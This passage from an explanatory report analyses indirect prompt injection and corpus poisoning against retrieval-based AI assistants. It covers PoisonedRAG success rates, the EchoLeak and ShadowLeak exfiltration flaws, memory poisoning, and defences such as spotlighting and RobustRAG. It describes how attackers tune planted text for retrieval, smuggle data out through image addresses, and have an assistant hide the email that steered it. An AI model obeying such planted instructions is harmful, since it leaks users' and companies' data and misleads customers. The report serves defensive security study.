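The European standards body ETSI is less specific about either method. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), formally EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles for the whole life of an AI system. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, and never mentions retrieval. According to Wired-Gov, it builds on guidelines from the NCSC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and on a UK government code of practice. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

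ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, so a ticket planted in a searchable corpus would not count. ETSI's general requirement to check and sanitise data and inputs could still apply to the ticket, but a company that relied on the definition to decide what to check might examine the old conversations in its fine-tuning data but not the new tickets its assistant reads every day.

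ETSI says developers who fine-tune a model should record where the data came from and repeat their security tests after a major update. Anyone claiming to meet the standard must limit the system's access to other systems to what its function requires. Developers must also tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must tell users. If the NCSC is right about prompt injection, that duty would seem to apply to almost every assistant that reads text from strangers, whether or not its developer has fine-tuned it.

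*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), joint guidance from the German and French agencies BSI and ANSSI, applies a security approach that trusts no user or component by default. Its six principles are authentication and authorisation, input and output restrictions, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. None is a method of training the model. ANSSI's summary highlights limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. A developer could apply all of these without knowing how well the model resists injection.

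The table compares how the documents treat retrieval and training.

| Source | Retrieval | Training and fine-tuning | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| David C | Not discussed | A partial defence | Reasoning about how models work |
| NIST | Attack surface | Both | Published experiments |
| BSI, 2024 and 2025 guides | Both; a defence when sources are trusted | Both | Published research and invented examples |
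| ANSSI, 2024 guide | Both; a defence for access rights | Attack surface | Reasoning and known attack types |
| ETSI | Not mentioned | Attack surface | Existing good practice |

### Could any model be immune?

The security specialist Bruce Schneier goes further than the NCSC's David C, who says only that the problem may never be fully solved. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* quotes Schneier as saying that any AI that may encounter untrusted training data or input "is vulnerable to prompt injection". The arguments for each claim rest partly on how engineers build models today and partly on reasons that would apply to any model.

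The argument about next tokens belongs to the first part. The security consultancy NCC Group writes in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* that "modern models possess no architectural mechanism" for telling instructions from data. DFN-CERT (2026), the security team of Germany's research network, states in its slides that models learn the difference only during fine-tuning, which is a reason to expect better training to help. Engineers can also change the architecture, as Zverev and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did in their redesigned models.

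Other difficulties would remain even if a model never mistook a ticket for an instruction from its developer. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but the assistant has to understand the ticket and use it in the reply. A customer may therefore get a refund by falsely writing that a kettle arrived broken, without planting any instruction. Staff may also ask the assistant to do whatever a ticket requests. It then has to judge which requests are legitimate, and a label that perfectly identifies the customer's text would not be enough to decide that.

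NIST cites mathematical results implying that fully robust systems may be impossible "without additional assumptions". These results also apply beyond today's language models. One is that inputs unlike a model's training data can't be detected reliably when they overlap with normal inputs. Many planted requests would overlap in this way because they look like normal work.

The phrase "without additional assumptions" matters because a developer can often supply those assumptions by restricting the system. If the assistant cannot send email, no ticket can make it send one, whichever model it uses. Schneier's claim is therefore too strong if it means that every application that reads untrusted text is open to serious harm. It is much more plausible for a general assistant with many tools.

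Another reply to the argument from architecture is that people have the same weakness. An accounts clerk reads real and forged requests from the director in the same way, and fraudsters sometimes persuade clerks to pay them. Companies manage this risk by training clerks to recognise common tricks, requiring a phone call before a payment to a new account, and asking for a second signature on large sums. These measures make clerks reliable enough for the job, although nothing in the human brain guarantees that they will keep commands and information separate.

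This reply shows that a reader without a built-in separation between instructions and data can still be trusted with some things. It also supports defensive fine-tuning, which roughly corresponds to the clerk's training. But much of the clerk's reliability comes from the phone call and the second signature, which are the kind of outside limits that David C recommends for models.

The comparison also makes the model seem safer than it is in some ways. A clerk may know the director's voice, remember last week's suspicious email and warn colleagues about it. A clerk will also probably notice an attacker who sends a thousand versions of the same request. Software can provide some of these protections, and BSI suggests limiting how many prompts a user may send in a given period to make it harder to refine an attack. That would do little against an attacker who has perfected the text on a private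 copy of the same model and could then use it against every company whose assistant runs on that model.

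## How can a retrieved document steer a model?

A document planted in a corpus can steer a model only if the search retrieves it for someone's question and it then changes what the model writes or does. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Both conditions apply whether the document gives the model an instruction or only states something false.

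### Getting among the top matches

Suppose the company's corpus D holds a million documents, and the system gives the model the k = 5 best matches for each question. Write Top_k(q, D) for the k documents in D with the highest similarity scores for a question q. A planted document P meets the retrieval condition for q if

P ∈ Top_k(q, D ∪ {P})

Leaving ties aside, this means that P must outscore the document that would otherwise have come k-th.

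Suppose a customer asks whether the shop will take back a kettle without a receipt. Perhaps forty documents discuss returns without a receipt, and the fifth best of them scores 0.74. An attacker's ticket that scores 0.78 will reach the model. The other 999,960 documents don't keep it out, because they cover other topics, such as descaling and late parcels, and score lower. The attacker needs only to guess what customers ask and write something similar.

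Similarity measures relevance, not trustworthiness, so a false ticket can displace a legitimate document from one of the five places. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this as a separate harm, because the model loses good evidence even if it never follows a planted instruction.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a larger corpus is safer by planting one text per question in 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The planted text was less likely to reach the top five when the legitimate documents scored higher, but the size of the collection had no visible effect. In the largest collection, the fifth-best legitimate document scored 0.75 on average when the planted text got in, and as high as 0.82 when it didn't. The company's assistant is therefore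 probably harder to attack on refunds, if the wiki covers them thoroughly, than on a rare kettle part that one old page mentions.

A planted general instruction with nothing added never reached the top five results in any of the 11 collections. Chang and colleagues then used an automated search to find about ten extra tokens that made the text more similar to a chosen question. With these tokens, the text reached the top five almost every time in most collections. The token search cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model.

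The attacker needed access to the target's embedding model, or a good guess at which one it was. Text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model, while text tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that add a keyword search or rescore the candidates.

### Changing the answer

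For the generation condition, Zou and colleagues require that the model M gives the attacker's chosen answer R when the planted document is the only one it reads:

M(q, {P}) = R

An attacker can check this in advance on another model. In actual use, though, the model reads P beside other documents, so the attack succeeds only if

M(q, Top_k(q, D ∪ {P})) = R

If the attacker wants an action instead of an answer, R can stand for that action, such as forwarding a message. Assuming that a document has no effect unless the system retrieves it, the chance of success is

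Pr(success) = Pr(P is retrieved) × Pr(M produces R | P is retrieved)

Many published tests measure only the last factor, how the model reacts to an attack once it is in the context. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier work on indirect injection for placing the malicious text there directly, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the attack. Such tests don't measure how often the system would retrieve an attack.

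Zou and colleagues tested whether passages planted in a corpus would be retrieved and change a model's answers. They took 100 questions from each of three datasets, whose corpora held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it. They put the question at the start of each passage so that the search would find it. The system retrieved five texts per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. It gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. With a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were between 94% and 100%.

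They also tried planting other kinds of text. These are the results for the corpus of 2.7 million:

| Planted text, five copies or versions per question | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised to force the answer, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction that includes the question | 73% | 62% |
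| The question followed by a false passage | 96% | 97% |

Passages containing only the question always reached the model but gave it no reason to answer wrongly. The model never read the optimised text, which might have worked if it had. The false passages made up less than half of the retrieved texts and still changed 69% of the answers, so an attacker doesn't always have to fill the context.

The attacker in this experiment could not read the corpus or query either the retriever or the model that wrote the answers. The attacker knew each question, however, and could add five texts to the corpus for it. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after planting the texts, the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time, so it did not depend heavily on knowing the exact wording.

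The number of planted texts is a bigger problem for applying these results to a real product. The attacker planted five texts and the model read five retrieved texts, so all five usually came from the attacker. We therefore can't tell much from the 97% success rate about how the model would choose between good and bad evidence.

### Do the high success rates hold?

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when more planted texts than correct ones are retrieved. This is a little too strong, given the 69% above, but later results mostly support it. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the corpus of 2.7 million texts with GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time. They think this was lower than the original 97% because of the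 model. When they added more texts containing the correct answers, the rate fell to 11%, and when they added even more, it fell to 3%.

Other attacks were less affected by this. One that presents the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as the latest information fell from 88% to 50% and then 20% in the same three corpora. Of the ten models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared, Claude was clearly the most resistant, but none was safe.

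Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG on a system that split documents into chunks and rescored the best candidates with a second model, called a reranker. Together, these steps cut the attack's success rate from 84–93% to 12–17%. Splitting can separate the part of a text that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model, and rerankers give higher scores to passages that clearly answer the question on their own.

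Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems, in which each chunk works on its own and is written to score well with the reranker. It succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Their attacker could tune the text on an openly available reranker of the same type as the target's, a real but not unusual advantage. *Confundo* (2026) argues that developers who test a system only with older attacks, which splitting weakens, could get a false sense of security.

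Splitting documents into chunks would probably protect the company less than these results suggest. Nie and colleagues used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, much smaller than the usual few hundred tokens. A short ticket would fit into one usual-sized chunk without being split.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, gave the attacker a harder task and used a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Korn planted one document per question in a corpus of 2.68 million passages and kept only questions for which the ten retrieved passages normally included the correct evidence. The planted document claimed that other sources were outdated. The system gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. A single document among ten can therefore still determine the answer if its author knows the question and writes persuasively.

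The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could run further searches before answering, and 24.4% for a system that wrote code to sift through about 2,600 passages at a time. Korn could not tell whether the sifting helped or the planted document was outnumbered by more passages. Either way, more searching made the model harder to mislead but did not make it safe. In an earlier test with five planted texts per question, Zou and colleagues misled an agent in 52% to 72% of cases.

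For agents with tools, the result depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Chang and colleagues planted one email per question in a real employee's mailbox from the Enron archive and asked a GPT-4o agent ordinary questions about the mail. With their two methods, the search found the planted email almost every time. The agent sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs, but ran a malicious program in only 2% to 4%. When several agents shared the work, the malicious program ran in 72% to 80% of runs. They suggest that the agent running the program did not have the planted email in its input and accepted the program because it came from another agent.

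The rates above 90% therefore come from attacks built for the system under test. An attacker who copies a published method from 2024 will often fail against a system with reranking or plenty of correct documents, but one who studies the target and knows what its users ask can do far better. All these rates were measured on models older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may be harder or easier to mislead.

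### Falsehoods that need no instruction

A planted falsehood can be very simple. Suppose a ticket says the shop now accepts returns for 90 days, when the limit is 30. The ticket contains no instructions for the assistant. If the assistant retrieves it and tells a customer the limit is 90 days, it has answered from the documents it was given, as its developer wanted.

Training a model to ignore instructions therefore doesn't help, because the model would still have to decide which document to believe. Making the model disregard everything in the tickets would work, but then there would be no point in retrieving them.

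Falsehoods are also easier to get retrieved than instructions. Chang and colleagues found that their plain instruction was never retrieved. Korn's plain falsehoods, which GPT-5.2 wrote in an encyclopaedic style without optimising them for retrieval, were among the top ten results for about 61.5% of questions. The two tests used different embedding models and retrieved different numbers of results, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because a false statement about kettle returns is already about kettle returns, while an instruction to forward emails has to be disguised as something relevant.

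When the basic RAG system retrieved one of these plain falsehoods, it gave the wrong answer 49.3% of the time, again counting only questions it otherwise got right. Multiplying the two factors (0.615 × 0.493) gives about 30%, close to the 30.7% that Korn measured overall. Since the falsehoods looked like ordinary errors, this also suggests how much damage an outdated wiki page could do without an attacker.

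*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) cites earlier research in which models tended to rely on what they had learned in training, or on the other retrieved evidence, rather than on a text that contradicted it. This should help protect the model on questions about capital cities, but not much on questions about the company's returns policy, which probably wasn't in its training data.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the question. It studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. For a given topic, these agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and videos, and anyone can edit or comment on many such pages. The researchers simulated adding a short recommendation to one of these pages.

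Planting as few as 13 words in a retrieved page was enough to steer the agents' reports. The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, their reports named the planted product or business 38% to 51% of the time. In one example, an agent recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited Reddit. A separate test used 460 risky questions about medical supplements, and altering a single page led the agents to recommend a fake compound about 10% of the time.

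*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a test that put one unreliable website among real search results in 300 cases. The highest success rate was 90.5%, and false claims that are hard to verify were the most dangerous.

A falsehood gives the attacker less control than an instruction. A false document can make the assistant misstate a rule, but can't easily get it to look up an unrelated customer and reveal their address. The difference is smaller when an assistant acts on what it reads. If the company's assistant could send email, a ticket giving a false email address for the returns department might lead it to send customers' details to a stranger.

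### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in detail, based on Aim's account:

1. The attacker sends the email. It reads like a normal business request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts doesn't flag it.
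2. The employee later asks Copilot about something internal. Copilot's search retrieves the outsider's email along with the company's own material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email. It takes the most sensitive details in its context and writes them into the web address of an image in its reply. The email also tells it not to mention the email. Copilot has a filter that removes outside links, but the filter misses a less common way of writing them.
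4. The employee's chat window tries to load the image. A security rule blocks images from unknown sites, so the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows. That service passes the request, with the confidential details inside it, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, and sees at most a broken image. The attack sends text from the company's files or messages outside the company. The attacker had no right to read that text, but Copilot had access to it because the employee did. This is the confused deputy problem that the NCSC's David C describes.

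Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began a fix in the spring and finished it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

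Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and links of this type from external content, and that the patches reportedly let organisations keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes limit what reaches the model, so they would help even if it remained just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a live AI product, though the only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email made Copilot fetch sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click.

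A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find private information in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The agent sent the request from the service's own computers, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and devices might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no publicly known victims.

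The company's assistant can only reply in a chat window, but it could still send data out if that window loads images from any address. A customer's ticket could then make the assistant leak an internal wiki page the next time a member of staff asks a related question. EchoLeak shows why the company should check which addresses the window can load images from.

### One document, many people and sessions

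Someone who types an attack into a chat usually affects only that chat. With a planted document, the damage adds up over every question that retrieves it:

affected answers = questions asked × share that retrieve P × share of those in which P changes the output

Suppose customers ask 2,000 questions about refunds in a month. If a false ticket is among the top matches for 30% of them and changes the answer in 40% of those cases, it produces 240 wrong answers a month. The attacker wrote only one ticket and doesn't have to be online when customers ask their questions.

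Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov call the middle term "recurrence". It is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page, and it can be very high even on the open web. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

Memory creates a second route. Many agents save notes from one session and search them at the start of the next. In the notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, the agent begins session t with

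c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the user's new request, M_{t−1} is everything in memory after the previous session, and ρ is the search that picks out relevant notes. If the agent reads a hostile document in session 3 and saves something from it, that text is in M_3. It can come back in session 4 or session 40, whenever a request resembles it. The note now has to meet the retrieval condition, and the original document no longer matters. Deleting the ticket doesn't delete the note. Unless the software records where each note came from, the note may also look like something that the user told the assistant.

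*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save an invented fact about the user, which the assistants could then use in later conversations. Telling the models to be careful helped some of them but not others. *PerMIT* (2026) cites an attack called Trojan Hippo that enters memory through a single tool result and does nothing until a later session. A filter that checks each exchange separately could miss it, because the exchange that does the harm contains no new outside text.

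*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and recalling notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Developers who restrict memory for security therefore lose some of that benefit. They can check notes before saving them, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing checks of this sort become much weaker when the attack is subtler than a plainly corrupted note, for instance when it is spread over several notes or takes effect only in a particular context.

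How many people a bad note affects depends on who shares the memory. A note in one person's private memory can distort only that person's sessions, but if the company gave all its support staff a shared memory, a note from one ticket could influence answers to every customer. *PerMIT* points out that this can happen without an attacker. For example, an employee might make an exception for a loyal customer who had lost a receipt, and the assistant might save that exception and later apply it to everyone.

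## When does retrieval lower the risk?

Retrieval lowers the risk of prompt injection when it gives the model text that attackers can't write in place of text that they can. It raises the risk when it gives text written by strangers to a model that would otherwise have read none. Whether RAG is safer therefore depends on what it is compared with and who can write to the corpus.

### Compared with what?

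Suppose the company wants its assistant to answer questions about returns. It could build a retrieval system, but it could also give the assistant no documents, let it browse the open web, or have staff paste whole files into the chat.

An assistant with no documents, web access or tools isn't exposed to indirect injection, so retrieval can't lower that risk. A company may still want retrieval, since an assistant that has never seen the company's returns policy may invent one.

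A vetted corpus is clearly safer than the open web, where an assistant may read text written by anyone, but a corpus of support tickets may not be. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) points out that search engine operators have spent more than two decades learning to resist people who game their rankings. The company's vector database has no such defences, and an attacker can get text into it by filling in a support form.

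Retrieval can be safer than pasting in a whole file because it passes only a few chunks to the model, so a planted sentence in an irrelevant part of the file may never reach it. Long inputs also seem to weaken some defences. In a test from *MINE* (2026), a defence that repeats the user's request after the document let through 16% of attacks in short passages and 40% in longer ones. But someone who pastes a file has chosen it and may know where it came from, while a search can return anything in the corpus, including tickets that no staff member has opened.

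The table gives the likely effect of retrieval on injection risk for three corpora. The entries are inferred from who can write to each corpus, not measured.

| Corpus | Compared with no documents | Compared with the open web | Compared with pasting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only pages reviewed by staff | About the same, if reviewers catch planted text | Much lower | Lower |
| Wiki that any employee can edit | Somewhat higher | Lower | Depends on the files |
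| Tickets that any customer can write | Higher | Could be either | Usually higher |

With the read-only corpus, an attacker has to get text past a reviewer or take over an account that can publish. Reviewers will probably notice a false returns limit, but they could miss an instruction hidden in a supplier's manual as white text on a white page. They should therefore check the text that the software extracts as well as the page on screen.

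The editable wiki makes every employee a possible attacker too. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) studies this case in Copilot for Microsoft 365, where an untrusted employee tries to change what the assistant tells colleagues who trust its answers. There are far fewer employees than customers, and an edit history can show who changed a page. An honest employee could also introduce an attack by copying a customer's message into the wiki.

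Any customer can add text to the corpus by filing a ticket, and the company can't count on the model to ignore instructions in that text. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) cites tests in which instructions planted in question-answering passages succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, both older than the best models of late 2026. If the company puts wiki pages and tickets in one corpus without filters, the corpus is as risky as the tickets, however carefully the company reviews the wiki.

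### Harmless documents can still change behaviour

Vetting a corpus can keep planted instructions out, but even harmless documents may change what a model will say. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered first without retrieval, then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

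Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.3% to about 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the paragraphs were harmless and 31.5% of the time when they weren't. Weighting these rates by how often each case occurred gives the overall figure:

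0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

More than four-fifths of the model's unsafe answers therefore came when the paragraphs it was given were harmless. An and colleagues read a sample and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by using a passage about police GPS trackers to advise on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents and that this training carries over poorly to summarising documents.

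This experiment measures unsafe answers rather than prompt injection, because the person asking wanted the harmful answer and nobody had planted anything in Wikipedia. A model could therefore do badly on this test and still ignore every instruction planted in a ticket.

An and colleagues also tested attacks typed by the user. They used an automated search to find text that jailbroke Llama-3-8B without documents, and most of it stopped working once they added retrieval. Text optimised with the documents in place worked better, though adding it to the question also changed which documents the system retrieved. So retrieval can disrupt a direct attack tuned to one exact input, but it is weak protection against someone who can keep trying on the real system.

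Later experiments suggest that the effect of harmless documents depends on the model. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on harmful questions with four kinds of context. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time with no documents, 41.3% when one document contained the answer, 4.3% when the documents were only on the same topic, and 0.3% when they were random. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers with random documents, so longer input alone doesn't explain the increase. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave roughly as many harmful answers as with no documents, or fewer, but Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more.

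Even a page that argues against a harmful act can make a model more willing to help with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that such pages raised harmful compliance across eight models by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. Responses were also slightly more harmful when models fetched pages through a tool than when the same text was placed in the prompt (2.66 versus 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5).

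Curating the source may do little about this problem. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Averaged across the models, refusals on one set of harmful requests fell from 97% without retrieval to 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with the web. On another set, they fell from 84% to 63% and 61%, respectively. Almost all of the drop came with adding Wikipedia. The difference between Wikipedia and the web could matter a great deal for injection, however, because it changes who can write what the model reads.

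A kettle shop gets few questions about weapons, so it can probably treat this as a minor concern. A pharmacy should test its assistant with retrieval on, because a model that does well alone may do worse with retrieval.

### Marking retrieved text as data

If the company has to include tickets, it can try to make them look different from instructions. Microsoft researchers proposed this under the name "spotlighting". Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions, each of which also tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text:

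- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so "my kettle leaks" becomes "my^kettle^leaks".
- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

The tests of delimiting, datamarking and encoding used 1,000 synthetic documents, each of which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack success rate was around 60%. Delimiting cut that by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to 0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four ordinary language tasks, but encoding badly reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made mistakes in decoding.

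The attack was simple, and Hines and colleagues counted it as successful only if the keyword completely replaced the proper answer. They also explained how an attacker might get around each version of the defense. An attacker who knows the delimiter can include it in the document to fake the end of the marked text. If the software adds datamarks only by replacing spaces, an attack written without spaces gets none. If the software encodes the document with a simple letter-swapping code, an attacker can write text that becomes a readable instruction once encoded.

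The proposed remedy for a leaked marker is to choose a new one at random for every request. A marker of five characters drawn from 30 symbols has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible values. This stops an attacker from guessing the marker, but the model still has to respect it.

Hines and colleagues said they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that a version that inserts a marker every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, which made them less effective as instructions. If that is right, spotlighting works partly by garbling attacks rather than by teaching the model where the data begins.

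Later tests have been much less favourable. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers recent models, and *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests delimiting on open models with fixed attacks.

| Test | Model | Attack success without spotlighting | With spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
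| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% |

*AgentShield* (2026) likewise found no benefit, or a worse result, in three of four models. The largest failure came from attackers who adjusted their text to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for attacks found by automated search. People in a public contest also found 265 successful attacks.

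These results don't quite refute the original paper, because *AgentShield*, *Tool Result Parsing* and Nasr and colleagues all describe the defence they tested as delimiting, which Hines and colleagues advised against using. Datamarking may be more effective. Still, Nasr and colleagues show an attack that succeeds against a related defence by presenting the malicious task as a step the model must complete before it can do what the user asked. Such an attack could work even if the model correctly identifies the text as coming from a document.

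Spotlighting is worth using anyway because it adds little overhead for the company, preferably as datamarking with random markers. Neither spotlighting nor training a model to ignore instructions can help with tickets that contain false information but no instructions.

### Answering from each passage separately

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose RobustRAG, which stops a planted sentence in one passage from changing how the model uses the others. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and software then combines the answers.

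Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the returns limit, and two are malicious. If it has to choose from a fixed list of answers, the software can take a vote. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the eight genuine passages, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and k′ the number of malicious passages. The leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

The malicious passages can add at most two votes to the runner-up, whatever they contain, so the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

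| Votes from the eight genuine passages | Worst result with two malicious votes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days: 6; 14 days: 1; don't know: 1 | 6 to 3 | Holds |
| 30 days: 4; 14 days: 2; don't know: 2 | 4 to 4 | Fails |
| 30 days: 1; don't know: 7 | 1 to 2 | Fails |

The guarantee can fail even when genuine passages outnumber malicious ones by four to one, because some of the genuine passages may be outdated or irrelevant. It always fails when five of the ten passages are malicious. Voting would therefore not have stopped the attack by Zou and colleagues, which usually filled all five places.

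Grouping passages also weakens the guarantee. With groups of two, there are five answers, and two malicious passages can corrupt at most two of them, so the other three still form a majority if they agree. With groups of three, there are four answers, and the attacker may control half of them. However, larger groups give the model more text to use for each answer. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests without an attack, using single passages lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, while using groups of three did not lower it.

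Free text is harder to count, because "30 days" and "within a month" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final reply from these alone. The number of answers a keyword needs is

μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and the developer sets α and β. Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers, in tests with one malicious passage. If all ten passages produce an answer, μ is 2, and two malicious passages can get "90 days" into the final prompt by themselves. With the settings they used for longer answers, 0.4 and 4, μ is 4, and they can't. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how many malicious passages to withstand, and a stricter threshold also throws away more correct details.

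When one passage in ten was malicious, RobustRAG cut the success rate of prompt injection on one set of questions from 97% to 12% or less with Llama 2, and from 66% to 15% or less with Mistral. On the same questions, RobustRAG's keyword version with Mistral answered 71% correctly without an attack, but Xiang and colleagues could prove for only 38% of the questions that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

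ReliabilityRAG, the method from Shen and colleagues, also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then uses another model to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages without a contradiction, prefers higher-ranked passages in a tie, and gives that set to the answering model together. The bound in the main theorem applies only if at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, so two out of ten is the limit. The contradiction checker must also make few mistakes, and the number of passages must be large enough.

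With GPT-4o-mini and an injection in the top-ranked of ten passages, ReliabilityRAG scored 78 out of 100 on short biographies, compared with 60 for RobustRAG and 66 for ordinary RAG. Its advantage comes from letting the model read whole passages instead of keywords. This also makes it possible for an injected instruction to add a link to an otherwise correct answer, which may pass the check for contradictions because it contradicts nothing. Shen and colleagues assume that an attacker's answer will differ noticeably from the genuine ones.

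Preferring high-ranked passages makes sense for web search but less sense for the company's database, where a high rank only means that a passage's wording is similar to the query's. The method also accepts other measures of reliability, so the company could instead rank reviewed wiki pages above tickets.

Neither method helps if most of the retrieved passages are malicious. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on the first set of passages by searching again for each candidate answer. The new searches could find genuine pages that the planted ones had pushed out, if the corpus contains any.

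Voting also suits only some of the assistant's work. Many pages may state the returns limit, but only one ticket describes a particular customer's broken kettle, so no other passages can outvote an instruction planted in that ticket. The guarantees cover the assistant's answers but not its actions. If the assistant could send email while reading a single passage, a planted instruction could take effect before the software counted any votes, so the separate calls should have no tools.

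### Checking where documents come from and who may read them

Ordinary software can also keep some documents out of the model's input. With a provenance check, it accepts only documents on an approved list. The list can store each document's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text.

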